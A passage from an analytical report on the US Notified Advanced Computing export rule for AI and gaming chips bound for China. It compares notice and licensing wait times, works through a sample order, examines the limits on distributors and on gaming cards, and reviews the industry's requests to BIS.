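An exporter that uses NAC has to wait up to 25 days for an answer, and may then be told it needs a license. It also can't use NAC to sell through a distributor, or to sell to more than one end user per notice. For most data-center chips, the risk of needing a license matters more than the wait, and licensing has slowed a great deal since 2023. For gaming cards, the limits on distributors and end users matter most, because they rule out the way shops normally get their stock.

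### Twenty-five days compared with a license

When NAC took effect, a notice was only somewhat faster than a license. BIS took an average of 38 days to process license applications in fiscal 2023, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. The average rose to 60 days in 2024 and 62 in 2025, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. A cleared notice therefore saved about 13 days at first and 37 days two years later, although NAC had not become any faster.

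These averages cover all kinds of products and destinations, so they are only a rough guide to waiting times for AI chips bound for China. Chip licenses took longer even for allies such as Canada and Japan. They averaged 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

BIS compares the 62-day average with 60 days in 2024 and the legal limit of 90, and adds that it had to work through a 43-day government shutdown. A critical July 2026 letter to BIS, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, compares the average with 38 days in 2023 and says that the Commerce Department has lost roughly 20 percent of its staff. Both comparisons are accurate, and together they show that most of the rise came before 2025.

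But the average probably understates the backlog, because it covers only the applications that BIS finished processing. If BIS decided 90 applications in 30 days each and left another 10 unanswered for a year, its average would still be 30 days. BIS put applications on hold in February 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). BIS processed about 30,500 applications that year, down from nearly 38,000 in fiscal 2023. Unanswered applications probably explain part of the drop, though companies may also have filed fewer.

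BIS does not appear to have published an average review time for 2026, so the newest figures come from two surveys, each with 31 respondents. In the CSIS survey, conducted from January to March, 56 percent of firms said their reviews averaged more than 180 days. The median was 210 days for the 20 firms that named China as a primary market and 135 days for seven other firms. In July, *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng 2026) found that 66 percent of firms had licenses pending for at least three months and 31 percent had some pending for one to two years.

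Both surveys probably overstate the delays a typical exporter faces. CSIS recruited its respondents through trade associations and acknowledges that firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. Zheng wrote for the US-China Business Council, whose members want easier trade. Even so, several firms told CSIS that applications for China seemed to be stuck at the final stage while officials waited for guidance from BIS's leadership, and an average of completed cases would leave these out.

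None of these figures measures NAC notices. BIS may well answer those on time, but the licensing backlog is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 25-day limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications* requires BIS to resolve every application or refer it to the president within 90 days, yet only 22 percent of the firms in the CSIS survey reported average times within that limit. The 25-day limit would not protect an exporter if BIS missed it, because the exporter would still have to wait for an answer before shipping.

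### One order, from best case to worst

In the best case, notification does not delay the 400 cards going to Chengdu. If the company needs six weeks to build the first 100 cards and files its notice when production starts, BIS's answer arrives before the cards are ready. The same notice covers the later 300 cards. If the cards are already in stock, the notice causes a single 25-day delay.

In a bad case, BIS returns the first notice on day 20 because it names two end users, and on day 45 it answers the second by requiring a license. Suppose the company then takes two weeks to collect the evidence for an application. The total depends mostly on how long BIS takes over the license:

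| What happens | Calculation | Days until a final answer |
|---|---|---|
| BIS clears the notice | 25 | 25 |
| BIS requires a license and takes the 2025 average time | 25 + 14 + 62 | 101 |
| BIS returns the first notice, requires a license after the second and takes the full 90 days | 45 + 14 + 90 | 149 |
| The same, but BIS takes 210 days, the median for CSIS's China exporters | 45 + 14 + 210 | 269 |

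The final answer may still be a refusal. Some of Zheng's respondents reported applications that stayed pending for two years, far longer than any case in the table.

A notice is still usually the faster choice. If $p$ is the chance that BIS requires a license and $L$ is the number of days it takes to decide on one, the expected wait is

$$W = 25 + p\,(14 + L)$$

BIS has not published its refusal rate for NAC, but officials objected to about 11 percent of computer notices in 1998. At that rate, the expected wait for a company that files a notice first is about 33 days if a license takes 62 days, and about 50 days if it takes 210. Applying directly for a license would take 76 or 224 days, including two weeks of preparation. With the 62-day average, filing a notice first is faster unless BIS refuses more than two-thirds of notices.

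About nine in ten orders would take 25 days and the rest would take months, so no actual order would take 33. The company has to quote the hospital group a delivery date before it knows which kind of order this is. In the CSIS survey, 85 percent of firms said they now allow for licensing delays when planning sales, and 20 percent were restructuring their business to avoid items under certain ECCNs. CSIS doesn't name the ECCNs, but Nvidia similarly designed chips to fall below the band.

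Competition adds to the uncertainty. According to BIS's December 2023 answers, a clearance is valid only for the exporter that filed the notice, so two suppliers bidding for the Chengdu order would each have to file. If one filed two weeks earlier, it could promise earlier delivery of the same card. A foreign supplier outside the EAR wouldn't have to file. In Zheng's survey, 82 percent of firms said their pending licenses covered items with comparable alternatives from non-US suppliers. That figure covers many industries and probably overstates how easily a buyer could replace an Nvidia card, because the buyer's software would also need to work on the new chip.

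Nvidia and AMD could clear up much of this by reporting their own experience, but neither appears to have told investors how many NAC notices it filed, how long the answers took or which deliveries it could not promise as a result. Without those disclosures, the public cannot compare the 25-day legal limit with actual waiting times.

A bill before the U.S. Congress would require BIS to report its average and median processing times for license applications and the numbers approved, denied and returned. It would also direct BIS to decide within 90 days and order an audit of the review process, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*. The reports would be more useful for measuring notification delay if they listed NAC notices separately. If BIS counted the notices as license applications, a large number of 25-day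 answers would make licensing look faster than it was.

### Why gaming cards have the hardest time

Gaming cards usually reach their buyers through distributors and shops, so there is no end user to name yet at the time of export, and waiting longer would not help.

Suppose a board maker wants to sell 10,000 RTX 5090s through shops in China, one per customer. It can't name the distributor on a notice, and the shops are not end users. To use NAC, it would have to identify each customer before the sale and file a separate notice, and the customer would then wait 25 days for the card. The 10,000 notices would be more than three times the number BIS expected from all exporters in a year.

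NAC can work for gaming cards if a large user, such as a chain of internet cafes, orders directly from the exporter. But the buyer would then lose services that a local distributor usually provides, such as credit, import paperwork and repairs, and a chain that wanted 50 cards might not find the savings worth the trouble.

Nvidia's versions of its fastest cards for China, such as the RTX 5090D, reduced the effect of these limits on gamers. Companies that build cards around Nvidia's processors have less choice, because they can only sell the versions Nvidia supplies.

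Professional workstation cards may be the most awkward case. A film studio that wants 30 cards with a TPP above 4,800 is easy to identify, and officials could review it like any other buyer. But if the studio buys through a reseller, the exporter can't include the reseller in the notice, even if everyone knows where the cards are going.

Servers can have the same problem. In its January 2024 comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association described a chip maker that ships to a contract manufacturer, which builds servers and sells them to distributors, who resell them. The example concerned a different authorization, but the chip maker would not know whom to name in a NAC notice either. Large data-center orders are easier because the buyer usually negotiates the specifications long before delivery.

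BIS has not relaxed these limits. Its guidance page still listed both the single end user and the ban on distributors in August 2026.

### What the industry asked for

The Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS on January 17, 2024, that NAC was "effectively a new license requirement". The US-China Business Council (2024) called it "a slimmed-down license" and asked BIS to turn it into a true exception. The association objected partly to the timing. BIS had published the rule before the filing system was ready and, according to the association, before the agencies had settled how to review notices or resolve disagreements.

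On April 29, 2024, the association repeated several requests that BIS had not addressed in its revision of the rule earlier that month. Some of its smaller questions did get answers, but its main proposals did not succeed:

| Request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A formal review process, with an appeal if BIS requires a license | Not adopted; the exporter has to apply for a license |
| One review of each product and end user, then annual reports if no further notices are needed | Not adopted, though one notice can cover repeated shipments |
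| Bulk authorizations, with reports after shipment | Not adopted; the notice still comes first |
| No notice for Chinese-owned buyers if the chips stay outside D:5 countries and Macau | Not adopted |
| An explanation of when a purchase order is necessary | Necessary before export; the text does not list it among the contents of a notice |
| Guidance on what period the stated quantity should cover | Exporters may estimate future sales, but BIS has not set a period |

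The association's request for one review per product and end user is closer to the present rule than it looks. Since clearances don't expire, a company that estimates its future sales generously may need only one notice for a regular customer. The main difference is that the request would have removed the limit on quantity. BIS had good reason to keep that limit, since the risk a buyer poses can depend on whether it receives 400 cards or 40,000.

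An appeal would be less work for BIS than a license application. If officials confused the hosting company in Chengdu with a military supplier of a similar name, an appeal would let the exporter correct the mistake with a few documents. Without one, the exporter has to make the same point in a license application, which could take months.

The association also asked whether a company should estimate six months of shipments or two years. A company that estimates too low has to file another notice and wait again, but a high estimate could make officials suspicious of an ordinary customer. Customers often order a few samples first, as the association pointed out, so the exporter may have to estimate shipments before the customer has decided to buy anything.

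### Is the delay part of the purpose?

The best defense of the wait is that officials can stop a sale only before the chips leave. After delivery, BIS can investigate the buyer, fine the exporter or restrict future sales, but it probably can't get the chips back. A later check can reveal that the buyer passed them to a weapons laboratory, but it can't prevent the transfer.

The computer reviews of 1998 support this defense. If exporters had reported after shipment, as the chip industry proposed for NAC, officials would have learned about the 85 sales they blocked too late to stop them. This justifies delaying the first sale to a new buyer and asking who that buyer is. Some uncertainty is also justified, because a published list of everything that worries reviewers would help dishonest buyers prepare their answers.

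It does not justify keeping the cards in a warehouse after the review is over. If officials finish on day 6, the exporter probably still has to wait until day 25, and the other 19 days add no protection. There is also little reason to start a new 25-day period because a price increase has used up the dollar limit in a notice, when the buyer, the card and the number of cards are unchanged.

The defense also doesn't account for the licensing backlog. A reviewer who still has doubts on day 25 may need only another week or two, but the rule offers no extension, so it is safer to require a license. The exporter then joins a queue that is long partly because BIS has lost experienced officials, as the lawyers Timura and Toussaint described in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (2026). BIS could avoid some of these cases by letting the exporter agree to a short extension,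 which would give officials enough time and spare the company a wait of several months.

The ban on distributors is reasonable when nobody knows who will use the chips, but not when a reseller can name the film studio that ordered them. For cards sold over the counter, BIS could let a distributor file a notice for its stock if it agreed to sell only a few cards to each customer and keep records of larger buyers. Gamers could then buy the card without a government review of each purchase. Someone could still send 50 people to 50 shops, but collecting 5,000 cards that way would be slow and conspicuous.
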